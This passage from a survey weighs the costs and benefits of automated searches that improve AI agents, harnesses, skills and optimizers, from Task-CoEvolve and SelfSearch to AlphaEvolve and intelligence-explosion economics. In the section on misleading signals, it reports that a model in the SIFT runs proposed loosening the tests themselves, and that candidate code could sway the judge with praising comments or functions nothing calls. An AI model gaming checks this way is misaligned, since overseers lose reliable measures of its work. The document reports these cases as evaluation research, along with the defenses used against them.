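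The next table shows a search over ten candidate harnesses on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. The better of the two starting harnesses solved 52.8 percent of the tasks.

| Tasks for each candidate | Final score | Test runs | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 | 62.9% | 890 | $117 | 22.2 |
| 18, always the same | 55.1% | 180 | $12 | 11.9 |
| 18, new random sample each time | 59.6% | 180 | $8 | 9.6 |
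| 18, chosen by Task-CoEvolve | 61.8% | 180 | $30 | 11.5 |

Task-CoEvolve came within one task of the full search at about a quarter of the cost. It cost $22 more than a search using random samples of the same size, or almost four times as much, because the informative tasks tend to be long. It solved two more of the 89 tasks than the random-sample search, and four more with a smaller Qwen model. Each search was run only once, and the final scores come from the same 89 tasks that the searches used.

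Task-CoEvolve improved text-classification harnesses with far fewer evaluations than a full search. With 20 percent of the usual evaluations, it reached 49.3 percent accuracy on separate test data, compared with 48.6 percent for the full search and 41.6 percent for the better starting harness. With 7 percent of the evaluations, it reached 47.6 percent. The searches used three repetitions.

For one search at each budget, Miyai and colleagues then tested all 60 candidates on the full validation set. At 20 percent, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.62, and the chosen candidate ranked twelfth. At 7 percent, the correlation was only 0.13, yet the chosen candidate ranked tenth. It was only 1.4 points behind the best because the top candidates had similar scores. With a correlation that low, the good choice was probably partly luck.

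Task-CoEvolve sets in advance how many tasks each candidate gets, so it cannot stop testing a plainly bad candidate, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine can, or run more tests when two candidates are close.

### Searching without a benchmark

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) avoids the resources that testing would use by leaving tests out. An agent rewrites itself over ten generations without seeing a benchmark task or a score. It learns from records of its earlier attempts at self-editing, which contain the reasoning, the tool calls and what went wrong.

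1. The starting agent edits a copy of itself twice, once with the instruction to look for missing abilities and once with the instruction to become better at changing its approach. SelfSearch keeps the records of both attempts and discards the edited copies.
2. In each generation, two agents, one for each instruction, read both records from the previous generation, edit their own code and check that the edits work.
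3. Each edited agent carries out the next edit itself.
4. After ten generations, the search ends with two agents. Only then does anyone test them.

The idea is that editing an agent exercises the same skills as ordinary programming. One agent had trouble reading a long record and built a text search tool. Its successor used that tool to find related tests in a software project.

A search took 22 editing sessions and cost $6.52 with GPT-5.6 models or $4.03 with DeepSeek V4 models. The table gives the success rates of the starting agent and the two final agents.

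| Benchmark | GPT: start | GPT: final two | DeepSeek: start | DeepSeek: final two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | 75.0% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 81.7% | 86.7%, 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | 53.3% | 60.0%, 58.3% | 68.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 43.8% | 55.1%, 44.9% | 65.2% | 73.0%, 71.9% |

The two agents' average score is higher than the starting agent's in every case. Yang and colleagues also ran two ordinary searches that tested each new version on ten SWE-bench tasks. These cost between $7.53 and $12.35 and produced agents of similar quality. The methods did not have equal budgets, and SelfSearch ran only once with each model family.

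The search cost does not include choosing between the two final agents. That choice can matter a lot, since on Terminal-Bench with GPT, one agent gained 11 points and the other only one. At the reported running costs, testing both on all 89 tasks would cost another $3.72 with GPT and $4.57 with DeepSeek, which is more than the DeepSeek search cost. The totals also exclude the researchers' work refining the search instructions over several pilot runs.

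Even so, this is one of the few searches that quickly recover their cost. On SWE-bench Multilingual with DeepSeek, the better final agent cut the average cost per task from 5.21 to 3.32 cents while solving three more of the 60 tasks. The savings repay the search's $4.03 cost after 214 tasks, or after 421 if we include the cost of testing both final agents on the 60 tasks. With GPT on the same benchmark, both final agents cost slightly more per task than the starting agent, so the search pays only if the additional solved tasks are worth the money.

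### When the cheap signal misleads

A cheap signal can promote a bad candidate or pass over a good one. If a full test follows, promoting a bad candidate wastes only that test, which cost about $6 in SIFT's Polyglot runs. Passing over a good candidate goes unnoticed, because nobody runs it to find out how good it was.

SIFT reduces the second risk by lowering an agent's chance of being chosen as a parent each time it is chosen, so the search returns to agents that the judge ranks lower. Without this rule, the o3-mini result fell from 35.1 to 30.1 percent. Task-CoEvolve gives extra weight to tasks with few results for a similar purpose. A new harness might fail an easy task that every earlier one could do, and a search that never revisited the easy tasks would miss the failure.

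The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses only real results, but few of them. Fu and colleagues object that it draws tasks at random for each agent, so an agent that gets easy ones looks better than it is. They instead test all their candidates on the same 50 tasks. This makes the comparison fair, but a long search may overfit to those tasks.

Exploitation differs from error because selection favors whatever raises the signal. During SIFT's Polyglot runs, the model that looks for weaknesses sometimes proposed relaxing the test itself, with longer time limits or more retries. The researchers blocked these changes by restricting which files an agent could change and rejecting any edit to the test code. SpecRSI's fixed list of checks serves the same purpose. Its scorer can waste budget on a poor version but cannot get it adopted, because adoption requires complete results from the real checks.

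SIFT's judge can also be misled by the candidates' code, which it uses as evidence. A comment that praises a change, or an impressive function that nothing calls, might win comparisons without improving the agent. The judge detected one such function on Terminal-Bench, but a weaker judge might not. Benchmark tests are the natural protection, but on Terminal-Bench, following the judge worked better than following the benchmark score. One way to resolve this conflict is to repeat the tests for a few finalists. At Polyglot prices, three more 50-task tests for each of two agents would cost $36.

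SelfSearch gives its agents no score to exploit, and it keeps the model settings, resource limits and records outside the code they can edit. But the search doesn't show whether a change helps with ordinary work. The GPT agents spent much of the last five generations building and refining a tool for reading their own editing records, and neither final agent used it on any of the 269 benchmark tasks.

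## Comparisons under equal budgets: improving the agent or working longer on the task

Most of the searches described so far were compared with other searches or with the agent they started from. Anyone with a fixed budget can also leave the agent unchanged and spend the money on more attempts at each task. Three studies from the second half of 2026 either compare these options directly or count what improving the agent costs, and they reach different conclusions.

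### Meta-Harness and the missing comparison

In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rewrites the harness around another model. The agent uses ordinary command-line tools to search a directory that holds the code, scores and full run records of every earlier candidate. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files per iteration, and testing one candidate could produce up to ten million tokens of records.

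In text classification, the best candidate scored 56.7 percent on the search tasks when the agent could read the records, and 41.3 percent when it could read only code and scores. The chosen harness scored 48.6 percent on separate test data, compared with 40.9 percent for the best hand-designed harness. In mathematics, a harness that looks up similar solved problems raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 4.7 points on 200 new problems, though a standard keyword search achieved most of that gain.

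On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. The harness they found solved 76.4 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, one of the hand-written harnesses the search started from, solved 74.7 percent, or about one and a half tasks fewer. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to set tasks aside for testing, and they checked the new code for text that fits only particular tasks. They did not test how many tasks Terminus-KIRA would have solved with the search's budget.

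### Four ways to spend five attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* makes that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version with the same number of tasks. Each of four methods may run the agent five times per task, or 445 times in all:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement gives each new attempt a summary of the previous one.
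- Harness evolution runs all the tasks once, has a meta agent revise the harness they share, and repeats.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task after every attempt.

All four start from a harness that gives the model only a command line. For harness evolution, the researchers used Agentic Harness Engineering, a system comparable to Meta-Harness, and switched off the part that looks for ready-made harnesses elsewhere. They ran everything twice with each of three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

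In one version of the experiment, the methods have no access to the benchmark's unit tests, so the model has to judge its own attempts. In the other, the tests provide feedback and identify successful attempts. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | |
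| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. Most of the decline came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 75.3 to 69.7 percent. The meta agent had only the model's assessment of its own work as feedback, and it revised a harness that was already working well.

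With tests, the 12-point gap between parallel sampling and harness evolution in the pass@1 column is misleading. Pass@1 normally means the success rate of single attempts, but for parallel sampling the tests have already picked a successful attempt out of the five, which is why its two figures are identical. In the last column, which measures both methods the same way, the gap is three points. It comes almost entirely from GPT-5.4 mini (74.1 against 64.6 percent). On the two larger models, the methods differ by about two points, and each method leads on one.

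After five passes through the benchmark, harness evolution's success rate per attempt (pass@1) was only 2.1 points higher than the original harness's. Nearly all the rest of its gain came from having several attempts at each task, which the original harness could have had too.

Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Opus 4.6 did not change this. Harness scaling solved 94.4 percent of the tasks at least once and sequential refinement solved 93.1 percent, a difference the researchers consider within the variation between runs. The budgets don't count the work of editing the harness, and this omission slightly favors the two methods that edit it.

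### Later tasks from the same benchmark

The comparison above doesn't test a shared harness on new tasks, so it can't show the benefit of reusing one. Parallel sampling needs five attempts at every future task, whereas a better harness needs only one. The researchers therefore ran harness evolution on 45 tasks, chose a harness using ten others, and tested it on the remaining 34.

The average success rate was 63.2 percent both before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With 34 tasks and two runs, a gain or loss of that size is about one attempt in 68, so the experiment could have missed an improvement of a few points.

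The missing gain matters because the search took fairly few attempts, about 275 for five harnesses on 55 tasks. If the new harness had matched the 4.1 points that parallel sampling adds without tests, it would have saved four attempts on each later task and made up for the attempts used in the search after about 69 tasks.

The edits suggest why the gain did not appear. Under harness evolution, the meta agent wrote sensible general rules, such as producing the required files early and checking them before finishing, but a competent agent often does these things anyway. Under harness scaling, it mostly stored facts about one task. For a task that involves compiling a verified C compiler, it noted which version of a proof assistant to install and when to run the installation step. This note turned two failures into a success, but it is useless for any other task. Some hard tasks stayed unsolved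 under both methods.

### Why long games gave the opposite result

The same researchers then tried harness scaling on many-step games that current models have not mastered. ARC-AGI-3 contains 25 public puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out even what counts as winning. The score for a level is the squared ratio of a human's number of actions to the agent's, capped at 1.15. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a human gets 0.25.

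The agents started from a strong existing harness called VISTA, with its memory switched off, and could take up to 2,000 actions per game.

| Model | Fixed harness | Agent may revise its memory | Agent may also write tools, skills and hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

Full harness scaling improved the score by about 80 percent with both models. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the small symbols on the screen. With memory alone, it tried combinations for 1,415 actions and solved one of six levels. When it could write tools, it wrote a program to read the symbols exactly and won the whole game in 256 actions. In another game, Opus 4.8 needed 133 actions for the last level when it reasoned in prose, but 20 after writing a search program.

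Tool reuse explains much of this. The agents wrote 11 tools per game with Opus 4.8 and 20 with GPT-5.6 Terra, and ran each tool about ten times. A single game is long enough to justify writing a tool, even if nobody plays that game again. A task that needs only one short program offers far fewer chances to reuse a tool.

However, the budgets were equal only in game actions. Thinking, writing tools and running them did not count towards the 2,000, so the full version may have used much more computation. In the second set of games, from the EdgeBench benchmark, every agent had 12 hours to write and refine a program that plays a game such as *NetHack*, and time spent revising the harness counted towards that limit. Over five games, harness scaling beat a fixed harness by 13.3 percent with Opus 4.8 and 8.5 percent with GPT-5.4, or about 11 percent overall.

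With GPT-5.4, the published scores show that by the end of the run, the gains from improving the agent had made up for the time spent on it. The next table gives the average best score reached by each point in the run.

| Hours | Fixed harness | Harness scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.0 | 32.8 |
| 4 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| 6 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| 12 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

If the comparison had stopped after two hours, the fixed harness would have led by eight points. Most of that lead came from one game, so luck may have enlarged it. With Opus 4.8, harness scaling was already slightly ahead after two hours.

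The researchers say the results differ from those on Terminal-Bench because the games leave a lot of room for improvement, require the agent to adapt to something unfamiliar, and provide detailed feedback throughout. On Terminal-Bench, a command line and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that the model can solve at all. The two experiments also tested different things, since a harness revised for one game never had to work on another.

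### Counting every token spent on improvement

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, look at an agent that improves while it is in service. Tasks arrive in a fixed order, and the agent's result on each one counts before it can learn from it. The RSI tax is the number of tokens spent on improvement, including attempts that change nothing:

$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{task}} + N_{\text{verify}} + N_{\text{explore}} + N_{\text{write}}.$$

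Verifying means rerunning finished tasks to compare the current version with new ones. Exploring means making extra attempts, analyzing old ones and searching for ideas. Writing means producing the new code, skill or note. A small remainder fits none of these categories. If a longer note makes the agent read more during ordinary tasks, the extra tokens count toward $N_{\text{task}}$.

Zhang and colleagues compare six methods:

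- Static never changes the agent.
- ReasoningBank stores lessons from each task and retrieves them later.
- EvoSkill searches for better collections of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts.
- Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the harness.
- Simple Reflection with Notes, or SRN, keeps one note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model revises the note using excerpts from the failures, and nobody tests the new version.

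Each method ran with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna on two streams of tasks, one with 105 tasks from seven software projects and the other with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

SRN had the highest accuracy in three of the four settings and tied with EvoSkill in the fourth. Its lead over the best of Meta-Harness, RRSI and EvoSkill was never more than three tasks, which is too few to call it more accurate. On average it used 65.6 percent fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2 percent fewer than RRSI and 71.0 percent fewer than EvoSkill, differences far too large to be due to chance. Compared with the unchanged agent, it scored 4.7 points higher and used 3.6 percent more tokens.

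Verification made up 74.8 percent of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1 percent for EvoSkill and 93.6 percent for RRSI. A simple count shows where this comes from. If a method reruns $p$ versions of the agent on the $w$ most recent tasks after every $u$ new tasks, it adds about

$$\frac{p\,w}{u}$$

test runs for each ordinary task. On the terminal stream, Meta-Harness tested the current version and one candidate on four tasks after every four new ones, which makes two extra runs per task. With DeepSeek, the measured verification cost was 2.3 times the cost of the tasks themselves, with some preliminary tests included. The tax therefore depends heavily on the schedule. Updating after every 40 tasks, with the same four tests, would cut verification by about nine tenths, though the agent would also improve less often.

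### A harness that was cheaper to run and dearer in total

The terminal stream with DeepSeek shows how far running cost and total cost can diverge. All token counts are in millions.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens for tasks | Tokens for improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 69.7% | 185.55 | 0 | 185.55 |
| ReasoningBank | 69.7% | 190.26 | 8.61 | 198.87 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184.13 | 578.45 | 762.57 |
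| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182.26 | 716.46 | 898.72 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187.40 | 418.34 | 605.75 |
| SRN | 78.7% | 214.37 | 0.28 | 214.65 |

Meta-Harness used 3.6 times as many tokens as SRN in total and solved one fewer task. It looks better if only the tokens for tasks are counted, because it used 14 percent fewer of those. Before it tested any new candidates, Meta-Harness used 211 million tokens to retest the current harness, more than all 89 tasks took.

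Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than SRN. If it stopped updating and kept that saving, it would need about 1,700 tasks to make up for the extra tokens it used on improvement, which is 19 times as many tasks as the stream contained. If it continued updating as before, it would never make up the difference, because an average update used 26 million tokens and the saving over the next four tasks was only 1.4 million. The final harness may use fewer tokens per task than these averages suggest, since they include the early versions.

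Using more tokens can be justified if the agent solves more tasks. Meta-Harness solved seven more tasks than the static agent and used 577 million more tokens, or 82 million per additional task. SRN solved eight more tasks than the static agent and used 29 million more tokens, or 3.6 million per additional task.

Much of the tax went into versions that no later task used. Zhang and colleagues put this share at 52.8 percent for Meta-Harness, 37.9 percent for EvoSkill, 23.7 percent for RRSI and 63.6 percent for ReasoningBank. Some of this is unavoidable because selection has to test candidates that lose, but some was wasted. In one update, Meta-Harness spent another 604,000 tokens testing a candidate that could not win, because the current harness had already solved every test task and the rule accepted only a higher score. In another, EvoSkill used 58 million tokens, as much as 28 ordinary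 tasks, and proposed nothing because its new sample contained no failures to learn from.

These results come from short streams, which limit how long an improvement can help. In the software stream, the agent loses what it has learned after each 15-task project. Updates come after tasks 4, 8 and 12, so they can help with 11, 7 and 3 later tasks. On the terminal stream, an average of 43 tasks follow each update. Zhang and colleagues also ran the terminal tasks in only one order and had to adapt several methods. The original Meta-Harness completes its search before anyone uses the result, and the original EvoSkill tests on a fixed set of tasks. Because of the adaptation, EvoSkill repeatedly retested its older versions, and this retesting used 497 million tokens on the terminal stream with DeepSeek.

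### Improving the improver once

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, spend resources on improvement at a higher level. Their improver is a "meta-skill", a package of instructions that an agent follows to improve other skills. The agent runs the current skill, works out why it failed, writes one or two new versions and tests them. A separate reviewer checks each version before the agent chooses one. The agent may write up to four versions of each ordinary skill.

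The agent first applied the meta-skill to itself. It could write up to four new versions, each scored by the average gain in the skills it helped improve. This score is like STOP's meta-utility, except that it measures the gain over the starting skill instead of the final score. Each trial improvement could produce only two candidates, which limited the resources used.

One revision to the meta-skill made the agent less willing to accept a new version that only tied with the old one. The original meta-skill told the agent to accept a tie if the new version addressed a known failure. The revised one requires evidence from an actual run that the failure is closer to being fixed. The share of tied versions the agent accepted then fell from 83 percent to 54 percent.

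Tao and colleagues used the revised meta-skill to write skills for 83 tasks in eight fields, with GPT-6 Luna as the model:

| Source of the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier method | 54.5% |
| Original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| People | 56.4% |
| Revised meta-skill | 60.7% |

The revision added 4.8 points, or about four tasks. Scores rose by 24 points in mathematics and 22 in media production, but fell by three to five points in natural science, cybersecurity and industrial tasks. Some of these fields have only a few tasks.

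Revising the meta-skill took 97.65 million input tokens, about 11.2 times the 8.74 million it takes to improve one ordinary skill. If the meta-skill is used to improve $n$ skills, spreading the revision's tokens across them adds a fraction $11.2/n$ to the input tokens used per skill. The increase is about 100 percent for 11 skills, 13.5 percent for 83 and about 1 percent for 1,000.

The same tokens could instead have been used to generate more candidates per skill. With a limit of four candidates, an extra 13.5 percent is enough for about half a candidate more. Tao and colleagues tested other limits on a subset of tasks where improvement had already worked well. The pass rate was 12.5 percent without a skill, 47.5 percent with one candidate and 82.5 percent with eight. It rose with each doubling from one candidate to eight, by an average of about 12 percentage points. At this rate, half a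 candidate more would add about two points, and probably less on tasks outside this subset. Revising the meta-skill seems to have been the better use of the tokens, although nobody has run this comparison directly.

The figure of under 15 percent covers only the higher level. Each ordinary skill still requires 8.74 million tokens and serves one benchmark task, so its user also needs to repeat that task enough times to make the skill worthwhile.

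### What a chosen harness costs to run

The cost of finding an improvement is easier to recover if the improvement also makes the agent cheaper to run, but searches that reward only success tend to make it more expensive. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) examined nine skills written by automatic optimizers with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each cost between 5 and 27 percent more to run than the skill it replaced, even with discounts for repeated input. Of 59 edits, 58 made the skill longer. About half of the added rules were instructions to check more, and none were instructions to read less.

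*HarnessPro* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes cost in the search. In each round, the system requests three kinds of revision to every harness it has kept: one to reduce cost, one to improve success, and one to balance the two. It discards any harness that another beats on both cost and success, and keeps up to three. The table shows results with GPT-5.5 on tasks that the search had not used. RHO is an earlier method that considers only success.

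| Harness | Terminal-Bench 2 | Cost per task | SWE-Bench Pro | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.5% | $0.89 | 59.0% | $1.88 |
| RHO | 76.3% | $1.09 | 80.0% | $2.68 |
| HarnessPro, cheapest | 72.9% | $0.43 | 72.3% | $0.80 |
| HarnessPro, balanced | 76.3% | $0.56 | 79.0% | $1.26 |
| HarnessPro, most successful | 80.8% | $0.72 | 80.7% | $1.97 |

The new harnesses save money by using a task's description to estimate how much work it needs. On a standard terminal task, the balanced version reminds the agent to avoid redundant checks once it has made 14 tool calls. After 26 calls it reminds the agent to finish, and after 44 it blocks further calls.

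These costs exclude the search. On Terminal-Bench 2, three rounds with ten training tasks, 20 validation tasks and a full set of candidates take about 660 runs. At the original price of 89 cents per run, that comes to roughly $590, not counting the model calls that analyze runs and write new versions. The cheapest harness saves 46 cents per task, so it would recover the $590 after about 1,300 tasks. The most successful one saves 17 cents per task and would need about 3,500 tasks, or 800 if each additional solved task is worth five dollars.

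*HarnessFlow* (2026) also reports lower running costs. Its harnesses cost an average of 23 cents per task across six benchmarks, compared with 35 cents for those from Meta-Harness and at least 40 cents for hand-written ones. Here too, the figures cover only the runs after selection.

### Why the results differ

The number of reuses varies more than anything else. On Terminal-Bench, the main comparison under equal budgets allows no reuse, and the task streams allow an average of seven or 43 reuses per update. Tao and colleagues reuse their meta-skill 83 times. With seven reuses, revising it would have added 160 percent to the cost of each skill instead of 13.5 percent. Even methods of the same kind can have very different break-even points. In *SkillMOO* (2026), a search for better and cheaper skills cost between $1.76 and $13.73 per task and took 5 to 682 uses to pay for itself, with a median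 of 45. In *EvoClawBench* (2026), agents wrote skills from their own experience. On the tasks where the researchers measured costs, the skills never saved as many tokens as the agents used to write them, because later runs used no fewer tokens. The skills did save time overall after 9 or 14 uses, depending on when the agent wrote them.

Reuse helps only if what the agent has learned applies to later tasks. Terminal-Bench tasks range from mail servers to compilers, and a fact about one rarely helps with another. The meta-skill does the same job, diagnosing and rewriting a skill, whatever field the skill concerns. But similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because HarnessPro gained 11 points on unseen Terminal-Bench tasks while the harness evolution experiment gained nothing on the same benchmark. The two used different models and starting harnesses. They also selected harnesses differently: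 HarnessPro compared up to nine new candidates per round on 20 validation tasks, while harness evolution produced one new harness per round and chose among them using ten validation tasks. Pan and colleagues did not test what extra attempts with the original harness would have achieved.

Feedback also differed. With unit tests, harness evolution raised GPT-5.4's success rate per attempt by 2.7 points, and without them it lowered the rate by 5.6. HarnessPro had no official tests either, so a model wrote its own. In a preliminary check, these caught 83 percent of failures, compared with 42 percent when a model read the record of a run and judged it. The agents in *Skill∞* had the most feedback, including the tests and reference solutions for their training tasks and exact error messages. One message showed that an exported 3D part was off by 103 units where the limit was 0.0002, and the agent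 traced this to a missing coordinate transformation. SRN is a counterexample, since it did well with only excerpts and a pass or fail, but a note takes so few resources that it can be wrong fairly often without wasting much.

Finally, the studies count different things. The Terminal-Bench comparison leaves out the tokens used for editing because one edit uses few compared with a new attempt. That omission would matter for Meta-Harness in the task streams, where sessions that analyzed old runs and wrote new code took a quarter of the improvement tokens. Token counts also treat all input alike, although providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed. This hardly affects the comparison for *Skill∞*, because even with such text at a tenth of the price, the input for revising the meta-skill costs as much as the input for 11 ordinary improvements.

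Leaving out the cost of the search can change a comparison much more. *MESH-Harness* (2026) compares its own search with Meta-Harness on four sets of tasks. Running the harnesses it selected on the test tasks cost $1.98, compared with $3.55 for those Meta-Harness selected, a saving of 44 percent. Including the searches, the totals were $166.61 and $195.05, a saving of 15 percent. The search accounted for over 98 percent of the total in both cases.

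## Evidence from production systems and AI laboratories

The search accounted for most of the total in the MESH-Harness comparison because the chosen harness then ran on only a few test tasks. The search is a small share of the total for a company that builds the result into every training run or data center, provided the result works as well in practice as in the tests.

### VeLO: 4,000 TPU-months for one optimizer

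An optimizer is the rule that changes a neural network's weights at each step of training. People designed the common ones, such as Adam, but a learned optimizer is itself a small neural network. Choosing its weights, like choosing an improver, takes a lot of computation because a candidate has to train other networks before anyone can score it.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, used about 4,000 TPU-months (2.9 million hours on Google's AI chips) to train an optimizer on image models, language models and several other kinds of network. VeLO was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on half of their test tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on 14 percent. It also usually beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, even when NAdamW's settings were tuned with 1,000 trials per problem.

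These speeds are measured in training steps, not time. A VeLO step takes more computation than an Adam step because one network generates the weights of a second, which calculates the change to each parameter. The extra computation doesn't depend on how many examples the model processes per step, so it matters most when that number is small.

How soon VeLO could save as much compute as its training used depends mainly on what its users would otherwise have done. The table applies the break-even formula to models that take one chip-hour to train. The first row assumes that a VeLO step takes 10 percent longer than an Adam step, and the other two rows assume that a VeLO run takes as long as one trial.

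| What one VeLO run replaces | Chip-hours saved per model | Models needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One Adam run with four times as many steps | 0.725 | 4.0 million |
| Ten trials with different settings | 9 | 324,000 |
| 1,000 trials | 999 | 2,900 |

For models that take 1,000 chip-hours to train, every number in the last column would be 1,000 times smaller. That would make VeLO a good investment for a large company if the savings were real.

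An independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), found that VeLO reduced training loss no faster than its competitors on a standard optimizer benchmark and did not reliably find better solutions. VeLO also requires the number of training steps to be set in advance, and the evaluation found that this number needs tuning for each problem, so a user may still have to run trials. If VeLO saves nothing per use, it cannot make up for the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it, however often it is used.

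Later work instead reduced the compute needed to select an improver. *Celo* (2025) describes a learned optimizer that took 24 GPU-hours to train and outperformed tuned standard optimizers on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. That is about 120,000 times less than VeLO took, ignoring the difference between the chips. An optimizer that saves nine hours per model would recover 24 hours after three models. The 24 hours include only the final optimizer's training, not the experiments that led to its design.

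### AlphaEvolve in Google's own systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is an improver in the sense used here, though its own code stays fixed. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user supplies a description of the problem in words, a simple starting program, and a function that scores programs. The system keeps a population of programs. In each step, language models rewrite some of the better ones, and the function scores the results.

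*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to computing on encrypted data and describes how it selects programs. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores each new program, then adds only correct, high-ranking programs to the population. It also tries to keep the population varied, for example in program length, so that the search does not settle on one design too early.

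A user can save computation by arranging the tests in stages of increasing difficulty, much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. This makes it practical to use on the order of 100 compute-hours to test one promising candidate. If a search produces 1,000 candidates and a full test takes 100 compute-hours, fully testing all of them would take 100,000 compute-hours. If a one-hour test first removes 90 percent of the candidates, the total falls to 11,000.

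Google DeepMind reported that in production, a new rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications in a kernel, a low-level program that runs on the AI chips. This made the kernel 23 percent faster on average, which reduced the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. A program that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time, so the kernel accounted for roughly a twentieth of training time.

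A one percent gain is small compared with those in the earlier experiments, but it recurs in every training run that uses the kernel, and each run is enormous. Google's engineers could also measure the kernel's speed on the chips and matrix sizes they needed it for, so they didn't have to guess whether the result would transfer.

These deployments show that such a search can produce something valuable, but its return is unknown because Google DeepMind has not published what each search cost, how many others found nothing useful, or what its engineers would have achieved with the same time and computation. Companies also have little reason to announce failed searches. The unpublished costs include human work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics put considerable effort over many months into finding constraints and scoring rules that would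 guide it towards valid solutions.

### When one test is a training run

A kernel can be timed in seconds, but a new training method is much harder to test because someone has to train a model with it. For a sense of scale, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Commenting on backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

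The next table shows what tests of different sizes would cost if a full run took $10^{26}$ operations. The figures are based on an H100, a common Nvidia chip, costing $2.50 per hour and performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in practice.

| Size of the test | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full training run | 69 million | $174 million |
| 1 percent of a full run | 694,000 | $1.7 million |
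| 0.1 percent | 69,400 | $174,000 |
| One chip for 40 hours | 40 | $100 |

STOP's sandbox limits allow 125 test runs per round. If each cost 1 percent as much as a full training run, one round would cost $217 million, more than the full run itself. At 0.1 percent, it would cost $22 million. A training method that saves 1 percent, as AlphaEvolve's kernel did, would save $1.7 million per full run, enough to pay for only one test at the 1 percent scale.

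A laboratory can therefore test many ideas only if small experiments are informative or if its researchers, human or artificial, need few experiments to find a good idea. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about how far either is possible. Most of their discussion concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware.

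### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research as production from two inputs, research compute $K$ and labor $L$, by which they mean the thinking that people or AI systems contribute. The effective research effort is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

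where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If $\sigma$ is above one, enough additional labor can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below one, research effort approaches a ceiling however much labor there is. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, quickly enough for human researchers to set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

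They estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimizes its costs uses more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and $\sigma$ measures how strong this response is. The first estimate was 2.58, which would make labor and compute good substitutes. If the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee.

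The second estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding labor without adding experiments achieves nothing.

The estimates differ because they measure compute in different units. The first model counts arithmetic operations. The price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards compute, as buyers do when they can substitute a cheaper input for an expensive one. The second model counts experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still shifted their spending towards compute, which buyers do when they can't manage without the more expensive input.

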